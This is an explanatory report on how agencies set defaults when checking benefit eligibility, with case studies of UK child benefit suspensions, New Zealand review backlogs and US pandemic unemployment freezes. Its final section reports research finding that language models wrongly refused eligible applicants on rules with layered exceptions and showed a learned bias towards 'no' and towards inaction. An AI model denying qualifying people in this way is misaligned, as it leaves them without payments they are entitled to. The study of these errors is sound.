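Congress has considered ending the pilot. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try again to attach a ban to the next spending law.

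## Benefits stopped while eligibility is checked, in the United Kingdom and New Zealand

When a government checks whether people still qualify for a benefit they already receive, it needs a default for whether to keep paying them during the check. In 2025 the UK tax authority suspended child benefit for 23,794 families who seemed to have left the country, and at least 59% of them were eligible. In 2026 New Zealand's welfare ministry stopped payments to thousands of people who had returned their review forms, because its staff hadn't processed the forms in time.

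### Why the UK began checking travel records

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million UK families and pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. With some exceptions, the claimant must live in the UK. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, checks this when a family first claims, but it may then hear nothing more from the family until the child turns 16. It relies on parents to report a move abroad, and if they don't, the payments can continue for years.

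HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million of child benefit in 2024–25 through fraud and error, or 2% of its spending on the benefit, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Families who had moved abroad were one of the most common causes, and HMRC had no reliable way to find them.

In a pilot between March and December 2024, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, compared passenger details from airlines with a random sample of 200,000 child benefit claimants. It gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. This check cleared 527 people, or 13% of the cases HMRC looked into, and their payments continued.

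HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants at once and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. It eventually judged 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments before checking eligibility. It estimated that the pilot prevented £15 million in incorrect payments.

### What changed in the first rollout

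When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it stopped checking employment records before suspending payments. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It therefore moved the check to the end of the process, by which time a family could have gone weeks without the payments.

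HMRC also sent a much longer letter, with 14 pages and more than 70 questions, to anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). It hadn't tested the letter on claimants. Operational and policy staff agreed both changes at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks.

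In the third change, the Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel records instead of one, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer search could flag a family that had spent a few months abroad years earlier. Some of the flagged claims were for children born after the supposed absence.

The travel data had gaps that made these changes more harmful. It covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have returned. So could people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through the Republic of Ireland, across the land border. Around 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland. Airlines also send passenger details before departure, so somebody who cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left.

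HMRC knew about many of these limitations, and the Home Office had warned it not to judge residency from the travel data alone. During the pilot, the employment check provided some independent evidence. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend a payment. But without the employment records, those staff had little chance of spotting a mistaken match.

### How HMRC found out

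HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and nearly 22,000 in the next seven. Each family had a month to reply, so HMRC expanded the scheme before it could have learned much from the early cases. Calls from claimants rose sharply in October, and by the middle of the month it was clear that many eligible families had lost their payments. HMRC opened more enquiries in the following week than in any other, and stopped only at the end of October.

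It then brought back a simpler version of the employment check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It apologised, gave families another four weeks to reply, and let them confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by employment records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed as eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
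| Judged ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Total | 4,183 | 23,794 |

In the pilot, the people cleared by employment records never lost their payments, so 39% of the suspensions affected eligible families. In the rollout the figure was 59%, but it would have been about 48% if HMRC had cleared the 5,327 in advance. Dropping the early check accounts for roughly half of the increase, and the longer search period may explain some of the rest. HMRC attributes the increase to easier confirmation of eligibility by phone, which probably means that some of the families counted in the 59% weren't eligible.

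The wrongful suspensions soon came to light, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected, and HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. Unlike a refused borrower, a family can prove that it was eligible. But HMRC was suspending thousands of payments a week, so a fairly quick response still came too late for about 14,000 eligible families. HMRC had finished 76% of their cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, leaving about 1,000 families still waiting.

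### When is it right to suspend first?

For a benefit already in payment, C_G is the cost of continuing to pay an ineligible family, and C_D is the cost of suspending an eligible one. In the first rollout, the probability that a flagged family was eligible was 0.59, so suspending was cheaper on average only if

0.41 × C_G > 0.59 × C_D, which rearranges to C_G / C_D > 0.59 / 0.41, or 1.44.

Suspending first was therefore the better choice in the rollout only if a wrongful payment did at least 1.44 times as much harm as a wrongful suspension. In the pilot, where 39% of the suspended families were eligible, the threshold was about 0.64 times. If the two mistakes did equal harm, suspending first was better in the pilot but worse in the rollout.

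The figure of 1.44 assumes that the other 41% were all ineligible, which HMRC has not shown. About 3% of the cases were still open in April 2026, mostly because HMRC had judged the claimant ineligible and the claimant had asked it to reconsider. Without the open cases, the ratio is 14,156/9,010, or 1.57. Because HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply, the 38% it judged ineligible may include eligible families who never saw the letter or found the form too daunting to complete.

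The cost of a wrongful payment depends on what HMRC would have done instead of suspending. If it had never checked these families, some would have kept collecting the benefit for years. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or about £6,300 per claim. That equals 2.7 years of payments to a family with two children. Few families would lose nearly that much from a temporary suspension, so suspending was probably much better than doing nothing.

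But HMRC could have sent the letter and kept paying until the reply was due. If the reply was due in five weeks, wrongly paying a family with two children for that time would have cost £225. Suspending first was worthwhile only if a wrongful suspension did less than £156 of harm on average (£225 divided by 1.44).

Eligible families eventually got their missing payments, so most of the harm came from being without the money in the meantime. A well-paid couple might hardly have noticed, but for a parent who needed the money for food or rent, the harm from overdraft charges, missed bills and worry could easily have exceeded £156. HMRC can't say how much harm was typical, because it had no data on how long restoring a payment took on average.

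The possible gain from suspending first was also small. If the average ineligible family had two children, paying all 9,010 families for another five weeks would have cost about £2 million, or 3% of the £60 million. HMRC might have recovered some of that, although collecting debts from people abroad is difficult. Nearly all the savings came from finding and ending ineligible claims, which HMRC could have done without suspending anyone before they could reply.

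Another argument for suspending first is that people answer letters faster when their money has stopped. A warning that payments will stop after a month has much the same effect without harming people who reply on time.

### Whether the 14 to 1 return counted families' costs

After the pilot, HMRC estimated that the scheme would return about £14 for every £1 spent, far above the £3 that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect from work on fraud and error. HMRC expected to save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million. These figures included some smaller child benefit checks, but £366 million of the savings would come from the travel data.

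The National Audit Office defines the return as the fraud and error prevented for every £1 the government spends on counter-fraud work. This leaves out the hours parents spent collecting bank statements and doctors' letters, and anything they lost while their payments were suspended.

At a return of 14 to 1, savings of £60 million imply that the first rollout cost HMRC roughly £4.3 million. If each of the 14,156 eligible families suffered £156 of harm, that would add £2.2 million and lower the return to about 9 to 1. HMRC hasn't yet added the cost of fixing the scheme, which included restoring payments and handling more than 22,500 calls, but the return would probably stay well above 3 to 1 after including that cost.

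The checks were therefore probably worth making, even after counting the harm to families. But their high return doesn't justify suspending payments before asking families about their eligibility, because it was calculated by comparing checking with not checking at all. Asking first would have saved nearly as much money with much less harm, and might have had a better return.

HMRC told the auditors that it had received few complaints and paid little compensation. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, or about £63 each. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and only about one in 280 of the eligible families did. As with appeals against health insurers, the low number may mean that few people were harmed or that few thought claiming was worth the effort.

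### Asking first

The second rollout began in March 2026, and HMRC now keeps paying families while it waits for their reply. They have at least a month to respond, and HMRC suspends payments only to those who don't. Those families then have another month to send evidence before HMRC makes a final decision. Courts have sometimes gone further and required a hearing before a welfare benefit stops.

HMRC has also tried to flag fewer eligible families. It checks employment records before contacting anyone, and the travel data now includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to the Republic of Ireland and claims for children born after the period abroad. The first letter has at most 18 questions, some of which apply only to certain families, and claimants can send documents online.

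Better checks reduce the share of flagged families who are eligible, which strengthens the case for suspending their payments. Giving families time to reply also changes who loses money, because a family that doesn't answer a clear letter within a month is more likely to have moved abroad than one that has only appeared in a list of flights. Silence is still imperfect evidence, since a parent may be ill, or may have moved within the UK and never received the letter.

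HMRC started with 50 new enquiries a week and raised this to 100 in late April, with a separate team checking every case. At that rate it would open about 5,200 enquiries a year, but its savings forecast assumes it will find around 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. It will have to expand the scheme greatly to meet the forecast, and may again be short of experienced staff.

### New Zealand's yearly reviews

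HMRC chose to investigate suspicious cases partly because it thought asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility would be a greater burden. New Zealand regularly reviews everyone on certain benefits. The *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025* took effect on 2 March 2026 and requires the welfare ministry to review these benefits at least every 52 weeks. The benefits include help with housing and disability costs, and the reviews cover about 330,000 people a year.

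The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), written before the law passed, gives the government's reasons for reviewing more people. Most pensioners who received help with housing or disability costs never had it reviewed, although these costs often change. The government also needed to know who had boarders, because it was about to start counting all payments from boarders when it calculated housing support, to avoid subsidising the same rent twice. It expected to save about NZ$238 million over five years by reviewing an extra 225,000 people.

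Reviews could also help claimants. In a ministry survey reported by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), four in ten people weren't receiving the right amount, and some of them were getting too little.

The ministry judged that it didn't have enough staff to do all the reviews by hand, so it automated part of the process. If a claimant confirms that their details are still correct, the software usually renews the benefit for another year. If the claimant doesn't provide the required information, the benefit stops automatically on the review date. If the claimant reports a change, a staff member has to process the form.

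A claimant who reports a change therefore depends on the ministry to act before the review date. In June 2025, before the new law took effect, the Ministry of Social Development (2025) wrote in reply to an information request that it had no tracking system to confirm whether people had returned their forms. It also couldn't say how many people had lost payments despite returning their forms on time. Without tracking, the ministry can't distinguish claimants who haven't replied from those whose replies it hasn't read.

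### The backlog

The Ministry of Social Development expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change, but around 80% did, according to its review summary, *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). For every 100 replies, staff had to process about 80 forms instead of 33, or about 2.4 times as many as planned. If the ministry had only enough staff for its forecast, about 47 of every 100 replies would have been added to the backlog.

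Fewer people than expected used the online form. The ministry's website also failed to send some emails telling people they had a new letter, which added to the work. Meanwhile, review dates kept passing. The Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), a trade union statement, blames the government for cutting more than 700 of the ministry's jobs, almost a tenth of its workforce. The ministry blames its forecast. Both probably contributed, since a larger workforce could have handled more of the work the forecast missed.

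The panel that checked the impact statement for quality had given an early warning about the forecast, noting that the statement contained no data on how many staff would be needed to collect the information by hand.

In August the ministry admitted that it had suspended the benefits of people who had sent their information, but it couldn't say how many (Oliver, 2026, *What's going on at the MSD?*). Staff then went through 51,000 files one by one.

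| Type of payment suspended because of the backlog | People | Average arrears paid |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | 2,460 | NZ$390 |
| Supplementary assistance, such as help with housing costs | 11,990 | NZ$140 |

The two groups overlap, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, so the union's total of 14,450 is too high. The number of people affected must be between 11,990 and 14,450, or about one for every ten of the 137,000 reviews the ministry had done by September. In some cases the ministry lifted the suspension before the next payment was due, so the claimant lost nothing. It cleared the backlog in mid-August and has paid arrears of about NZ$2.5 million. The largest payment was close to NZ$3,000.

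### When the state misses its own deadline

HMRC had some evidence against each family it suspended, though much of it was poor. The New Zealand claimants caught in the backlog had sent in their forms, and they lost their payments only because the ministry had not processed the forms in time. This is a clear example of a default triggered by a missed deadline.

An unread form is not evidence that a claim is invalid. Most of the forms waiting for staff presumably reported a change, but a change might raise or lower a payment without ending it. Suppose that 90% of the people in the queue were still entitled to their benefits. Stopping everyone's payments would then be right only if a wrongful payment did more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful suspension (0.9/0.1). A few weeks of overpayment is unlikely to do that much more harm than a few weeks with no payment, especially as the ministry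 can deduct an overpayment from later benefits.

The law apparently wasn't meant to punish people for the ministry's delays. As introduced, the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* required the ministry to suspend benefits when the claimant failed to comply. It also excused the ministry from carrying out a review if its automated system was disrupted shortly before the deadline. The benefit could then continue, so the bill's default when the system failed was to keep paying. The bill had no similar exception for a backlog of forms.

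The ministry also had little financial reason to hurry. It had to pay the arrears, but it owed that money anyway, and Waatea News reports that the law doesn't provide compensation just because the ministry wrongly suspended a payment. Deemed approval, by contrast, makes the agency bear the consequences of its own delay.

The ministry could have avoided most of the harm by recording each form when it arrived and blocking the suspension until somebody had read the form. Some people might then send in an incomplete form to keep their payments going. The ministry could limit this by requiring answers to the main questions and setting a date after which it would contact the claimant directly. It could also start with the forms most likely to end a benefit.

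### The winter payment that nobody protected

A separate mistake stopped winter energy payments, which help with heating costs, for 16,270 pensioners and veterans. Some pensioners had to complete a review because they also received help with housing or disability costs. If they didn't return the review form in time, the law suspended all their payments except those on a list of exemptions. The list protected their pensions but not the winter payment, because the people who wrote it assumed that the reviews wouldn't affect that payment. The ministry owed each person at most NZ$301.

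A member of staff queried the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began. But the ministry's senior leaders didn't learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, according to Waatea News. For more than three months, staff, claimants and MPs' offices asked about it and were told that the system was working as the law required, which was true, but the law itself was wrong. The suspensions continued through most of the winter because nobody who heard about them connected the individual cases and told someone who could fix the problem.

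The review recommended changing the law to protect the winter payment, watching more closely for problems after a change takes effect, and having independent experts challenge workload forecasts. The ministry expects later reviews to take less time because people's details will be more up to date. That may be right for people whose benefits are already reviewed yearly, but the New Zealand Government has proposed a bill that would add more benefits to the yearly reviews and allow more automated decisions. People on those benefits may also have years of changes to report, so their first reviews could produce another backlog.

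## Unemployment payments in the pandemic, first granted freely and then frozen

US unemployment agencies used both defaults within a year. In spring 2020 they began paying people who stated that they had lost work because of the pandemic, and criminals filed claims under stolen names. At the end of 2020 California stopped payments on 1.1 million claims at once, and at least 600,000 of those claims appear to have been legitimate.

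### Paying on the claimant's word

Regular unemployment insurance covers employees, so a state can ask the former employer why somebody left. In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for the self-employed, contractors and others outside that system, who often had no employer to ask. Like the pandemic business loans, PUA relied on applicants' own statements. According to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, in the first nine months applicants certified their eligibility, and the state then approved the claim and paid. The average payment was $232 a week.

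States received 8 million applications by the end of May, and checking each one before paying would have left many people without money for months. Most states limited their risk by paying the minimum benefit first and recalculating it once the claimant proved their earnings. But the law let states backdate claims automatically to cover earlier weeks of unemployment, which made the first payment larger. About a month after one claimant applied, the state rejected them for not completing its identity check, but it had already paid more than $9,000.

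### How thieves used the programme

The most common overpayment in regular unemployment insurance goes to a worker who keeps claiming after starting a new job. States can detect this fairly easily because employers must report new hires. In PUA, a criminal could instead file a claim in someone else's name without their knowledge and have the money sent to the criminal's own account. One person used other people's Social Security numbers to file about 250 claims in several states and received a 75-month prison sentence. Another filed false claims in more than 30 states.

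Each of these claims could look ordinary to the state that received it, and the pattern appeared only when somebody compared claims. In a sample of payments that GAO examined, one email address was linked to more than 2,000 other payments. Yet only 48% of the states GAO surveyed were using a shared database for such comparisons in April 2020, and 19% were using an outside company to verify identities. These shares peaked at 83% and 79%.

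Some states applied their new identity checks only to new claims and kept paying earlier ones by default. One state paid more than $13,000 over 65 weeks on a suspicious claim filed in July 2020, because its checks began in August.

### The $100 billion estimate

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimated that fraud in all unemployment programmes between April 2020 and May 2023 likely totalled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. The rate was higher in PUA than in the other programmes.

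GAO based the estimate on a sample of payments, which it compared with other federal records, such as lists of deaths and newly hired workers. For PUA, it selected 260 payments and read the state's case files where the records suggested a problem. Unless the recipient was dead, GAO counted a payment as fraudulent only if it had several warning signs, according to The Washington Times (2023). GAO then used statistical models to extend the results to all payments.

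The Labor Department objected that GAO had relied too heavily on a small sample and had measured the risk of fraud instead of actual fraud. In Federal News Network's interview *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling*, an interviewee defending the estimate said it was probably too low because GAO didn't have a full picture of the fraudulent cases. KSL's *Pandemic jobless benefits fraud likely tops $60B, government report says* reported that the department's inspector general had earlier found $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments. That figure doesn't contradict GAO's higher estimate, because it covered a shorter period and only four high-risk groups, such as claims under dead people's Social Security numbers.

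By spring 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion of fraudulent overpayments and recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of GAO's estimate of the fraud. States can't recover money by deducting it from later benefits if the thief claimed in someone else's name.

Even so, refusing everybody would have been hard to justify. If 13% of claims were fraudulent, refusing everybody would have been better than paying everybody only if a wrongful payment did more than about 6.7 times as much harm as a wrongful denial (0.87/0.13). The figure is rough because GAO measured the fraudulent share of money, not of claims. The comparison also leaves out the better option of quickly comparing claims before paying.

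### California stops 1.1 million claims

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, used software from a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters to screen nearly 10 million claims, according to KPBS (2022). The software flagged 1.1 million of them. EDD stopped those payments without warning and told the claimants to prove their identity through a new online service. Many lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve, and hundreds of thousands had gone at least a month without benefits when ABC10 published *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*. Later reports put the number of suspensions at 1.1 million.

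*Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on policy, found that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims, or about 55%, were legitimate. That figure counts the workers who passed the check by logging in and unfreezing their accounts. A few impostors may have passed, but the other 500,000 claims probably included many from eligible people who had given up, or who had already used all their benefits and had no reason to reply. The true share of legitimate claims was therefore probably above 55%, and may have been close to the 59% in the UK's child benefit suspensions.

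The Legislative Analyst's Office argued that EDD should have given people 30 days' notice before freezing their payments. This would have cost much more than the same delay for child benefit. At California's average benefit of $330 a week, 30 days of payments came to about $1,400 per claim. If all 500,000 unverified claims were ineligible, freezing first was better only if the average wrongful freeze did less than about $1,180 of harm. Several weeks without income could easily do that much harm to someone behind on rent.

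A week's notice would have lowered that figure to $275. Many people could have finished an online check within a week, especially if EDD had sent the notices in batches so that the service could keep up.

### Treating silence as fraud

California's requests for more information led to more doubtful refusals than the freeze did. During the pandemic EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because people hadn't answered these requests in time or because staff hadn't processed their answers. Each of its field offices had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff. As in New Zealand's backlog, a missing answer was often due more to the agency than to the claimant.

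About 200,000 of these people appealed, and 78% won. Using the same method as for health insurers' denials, the error rate is between about 5% and 78%. The true rate is probably well below 78%, because thieves also ignore requests for identity documents and have little reason to appeal.

Michigan had already tried treating a failure to reply as proof of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between claimants' statements and other records. The software sent people an online questionnaire, often through accounts they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The state then demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

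The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made on its own and reversed 93% of them. Unlike an appeal rate, that figure includes people who didn't complain. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. A wrongful finding by MiDAS was much worse than an ordinary wrongful denial because people lost money they already had, as well as their reputation.

### Identity checks as a middle course

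An identity check lets honest claimants prove their identity to the state within minutes and makes it harder to claim with only a stolen name and number. California introduced one from the company ID.me in October 2020. Claimants upload identity documents and usually a photograph of themselves, and anyone who fails can have a video interview with a trained ID.me employee.

Before the new check, small differences could hold up a claim, such as a middle initial where the driving licence had the full name. EDD sent about 40% of applications to staff, partly for this reason. But 20% of those who tried the new check couldn't complete it, according to a January 2021 state audit reported in LAist's *State Audit Finds California’s Unemployment Department Failed To Plan For A Recession* (2021).

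Later results come from EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023) and the 2024 edition. The totals leave out a few people who were still going through the check.

| Unemployment claimants in California | January–November 2023 | January–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Started the check | 692,944 | 1,152,943 |
| Passed | 69% | 87% |
| Failed | 23% | 6% |
| Gave up | 7% | 6% |
| Estimated fraudsters stopped | 78,247 | 7,028 |

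Most of the large apparent rise in the pass rate seems to come from about 648,000 people who passed in 2024 and were "pre-verified", presumably because they had proved their identity before. Without them, the 2024 pass rate was about 71%, barely higher than in 2023. The comparison is rough because the 2023 figures don't list pre-verified people separately.

Meanwhile, the number of suspected fraudsters fell by more than 90%. For each suspected fraudster the check stopped, about 1.7 other people failed or gave up in 2023, and about 19 did in 2024. Some of those people may have been thieves whom ID.me didn't recognise, and some honest claimants may have succeeded on a later attempt. Still, a check that was justified during a wave of fraud may not be justified afterwards.

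The video interview let many people pass who would otherwise have failed, including 88,728 in 2023. But it needs a fast internet connection, and EDD acknowledged that parts of California don't have one. About 77% of the people who failed that year never tried the interview.

An identity check also can't show whether someone has lost work. In one claim that cost more than $13,000, GAO found that the claimant had passed the check, then sent documents showing a job in a different state and lower earnings than the application stated.

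### Why the state overcorrected

California had good reason to act in December 2020. It came to suspect about $20 billion of fraud in its pandemic unemployment payments, and Congress tightened the PUA rules that month. But officials' choice of a mass freeze also depended on which mistakes they could see.

Newspapers can report fraud losses as a single number, and even prevented fraud is given a total. EDD credits ID.me with stopping more than $125 billion of identity theft, which is close to GAO's estimate of the total stolen nationwide.

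Wrongful denials were spread across separate households, and the official figures left many out. The legislature had ordered EDD to report how many claimants it found ineligible. By June 2021 the agency had reported 705,000, leaving out the 3.4 million it had disqualified on procedural grounds. The Legislative Analyst's Office could offer only a "best guess" that improper denials had left $500 million to $1 billion unpaid each year before the pandemic, excluding eligible people who never applied.

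The way the US funds unemployment insurance also encourages caution about paying claims. Employers pay for regular benefits, and their tax rates rise when former workers claim, so they have a reason to dispute claims. The federal government pays most of California's administrative costs and presses the state to avoid overpayments. But federal money covered all PUA benefits, so a state lost little of its own money by paying fraudulent claims. After the scandal, however, such payments could hurt state officials politically.

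### A default that follows the fraud rate

California could have checked a random sample of claims every week and set its default by the results, instead of switching from paying nearly everybody to freezing a million claims. It suspected fraud in about 13% of the federal benefits it paid and 4% of the state's own. If officials had considered a wrongful payment and a wrongful stoppage equally harmful, the grant threshold would have been one half. Both programmes would then have kept paying by default, although the federal one would have needed more checks.

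The state could have tested the flagged claims in the same way. If staff had investigated a random sample of 400 before the freeze, they would have found about 55% legitimate, give or take five percentage points. That is close enough to the threshold that whether to freeze the claims depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrongful payment did 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongful stoppage, the threshold would have been 60%, and freezing the whole group would have been justified.

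Splitting up the group would have been better still. The state could have immediately stopped claims that shared an email address with thousands of others, while continuing to pay people whose only warning sign was a mismatched address until they had a chance to explain.

Samples would have to be taken often, because fraud can rise quickly. One state saw a surge in July 2020, only a few months after payments began. The definition of fraud also matters. EDD counted state claims as fraudulent when people didn't confirm their identity, which produced an estimate of $1.3 billion. Another estimate was as low as $100 million. If not responding counts as fraud, every new requirement raises the measured fraud rate, which then seems to justify adding another.

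### What states do now

By 2024 every state had joined the shared database for comparing claims. In March 2026 the Labor Department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 10-26* offered states money to use Login.gov, the federal government's identity service. In June the department wrote to the governors of 53 states and territories and threatened to withhold administrative funds if they didn't act against fraud, according to Purifoy (2026) in *Punching In*. The American Bazaar reported that the letters require states to verify claimants before paying them, in place of "pay first, verify later".

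This moves the national default towards refusing payment while a claimant's identity is in doubt. The threat could also make wrongful denials more common, because administrative funds pay for the staff who sort out failed checks. In 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office noted that states faced no penalty for missing federal performance targets.

California now verifies more than 80% of its online customers within seconds by comparing their details with other records, according to EDD (2026). It may send the rest to ID.me, and staff make the final decision if that check also fails. EDD promises in *Making Identity Verification Easier and More Accessible* (2025) that a failed online check never leads to an automatic denial, because people can still apply on paper. Paper applicants must wait for their first payment until someone opens and reads the form, and in 2020 EDD couldn't do that for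 millions of claims.

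## How language models err when they decide eligibility

Most of the software in the earlier cases applied fixed rules or calculated a score. A language model can instead read a rule and an applicant's details and decide whether the person qualifies. Leading models rarely make mistakes when the rules are simple, but when the rules contain exceptions to exceptions, several models have refused people who qualified, and some gave the same wrong answer every time. A new prompt or an unannounced update can change which mistakes a model makes, so language models don't always lean towards refusal.

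### Rules with exceptions to exceptions

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested eight language models on 225 invented cases, although not every model took every test. Each model got the text of the rules and a list of facts about the applicant or claim. The researchers ran each case three times and used the majority answer. Two sets of cases, 99 in all, covered real requirements for British citizenship, while 68 cases used a fictional law on spacecraft crews and 58 used a fictional insurance policy for construction projects.

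Under the spacecraft law, applicants normally need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and veteran pilots with at least 1,000 flight hours are always exempt. An applicant therefore meets the requirement with

(500 hours and a licence) or (age 60 or over and a non-orbital mission) or (1,000 hours).

One applicant qualified as a veteran because they were 59 and had 1,000 flight hours and no licence, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "ineligible" in all three runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right every time, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini was right once.

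| Model | Correct on 68 spacecraft cases, March 2026 | Same cases, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | Not retested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 |

All the March errors were wrongful denials. GPT-5.4 also wrongly refused two of the 58 insurance claims. The policy doesn't normally cover damage that builders cause while reaching a defective part. It does cover this damage on projects worth at least £100 million, unless the defect was in the design, and on projects worth at least £500 million it covers design defects too. GPT-5.4 refused a valid claim on a £500 million project but accepted an otherwise identical one on an £800 million project.

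Simpson and colleagues propose two explanations. In "exemption anchoring", the model gives too much weight to the applicant's failure to meet the main requirement and too little to other ways of qualifying. In "exception chain collapse", it fails to track which exception overrides which. Exemption anchoring fits the veteran pilot case well, but neither explanation fits the £500 million claim, since the £800 million claim required the same chain of reasoning. GPT-5.4 may have mishandled a value exactly at the limit. The researchers inferred both explanations from the models' answers and didn't examine the models' internal workings.

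The error rates probably overstate how often these models would fail ordinary applicants. The researchers added 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models went wrong, and one researcher, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the expected answers for the insurance cases. The researchers also work for Aethis, a company developing a rule engine as an alternative to letting language models decide. The engine's 100% score shows only that it followed the rules that defined the right answers.

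### Why repeated runs and better instructions didn't solve it

In March the researchers ran the seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed another ten times each. All 70 answers were wrong.

Taking a majority vote over several runs helps when a model usually gets a case right. With three independent runs, a vote raises accuracy from 80% to about 90%, but it lowers accuracy from one third to 26%. When every run gives the same wrong answer, more runs add cost without correcting the error.

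They can also create false confidence. Suppose an agency sets its system to approve a request whenever repeated runs disagree. The veteran pilot would still be refused, because every run returned a refusal. A default for uncertain cases protects only applicants whose cases the system flags as uncertain.

The researchers then told Claude Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. Wrongful denials fell from seven to four, but the model also made 20 wrongful grants. For example, it approved an applicant with 499 flight hours and others whose medical certificates had expired. On this set of cases, the new prompt was better only if a wrongful denial did more than 6.7 times (20/3) as much harm as a wrongful grant. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4 made only one mistake, so the trade-off may be less severe for other models. The researchers tried only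 one such prompt systematically.

By April, Claude Opus 4.6 was making one error on the spacecraft cases instead of seven, with the same model name and prompt. GPT-5.4 had stopped making errors on the insurance cases, including 16 new cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had become slightly worse at the spacecraft law. Nobody had announced a new version of any of these models. An agency that had tested its system in March would have had outdated results six weeks later.

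Some of the remaining errors were wrongful approvals. On 20 harder insurance cases, three of the four model configurations approved the same claim, which the policy excluded. The fourth, GPT-5.4 set to reason briefly before answering, got all 20 right.

In a separate test, GPT-5.4 had to say whether contract clauses were of a certain type. With a standard prompt that included a few worked examples, it answered "yes" for 304 of 308 clauses, although only about half were of that type. The examples caused the model to say "yes" too often. When the researchers removed them and retested half of the clauses, accuracy rose from 54% to 93%.

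### A preference for "no" and for doing nothing

Experiments on moral choices also provide evidence about which way models lean, but it is less direct because moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares language models with people. In the first of its four studies, 285 Americans and four models received 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about helping others, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

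404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, which is a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. The models chose to help others 99.25% of the time when helping meant carrying on as before, but about half the time when it required a change of course. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

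Most of the models also favoured the answer "no", even when a rewording reversed its meaning. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, this bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points in people. Cheung and colleagues also compared versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases and the version without that training had neither, so the training probably introduced them.

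In an approval system, the effect of these biases would depend on how staff worded the question. A bias towards "no" would cause wrongful denials if they asked, "Should we approve this claim?" and wrongful payments if they asked, "Should we stop this payment?" A preference for inaction could also cause both errors, by leaving new applicants unpaid and letting payments to existing claimants continue.

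Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar bias on legal texts, which are closer to eligibility rules. Five models classified clauses and statements, first by choosing between two named options and then by answering yes or no. In English, the models chose an option 31% to 203% more often when "no" stood for it than when it was named. Four of the five also favoured "no" when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreeing, so they weren't simply inclined to reject things. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

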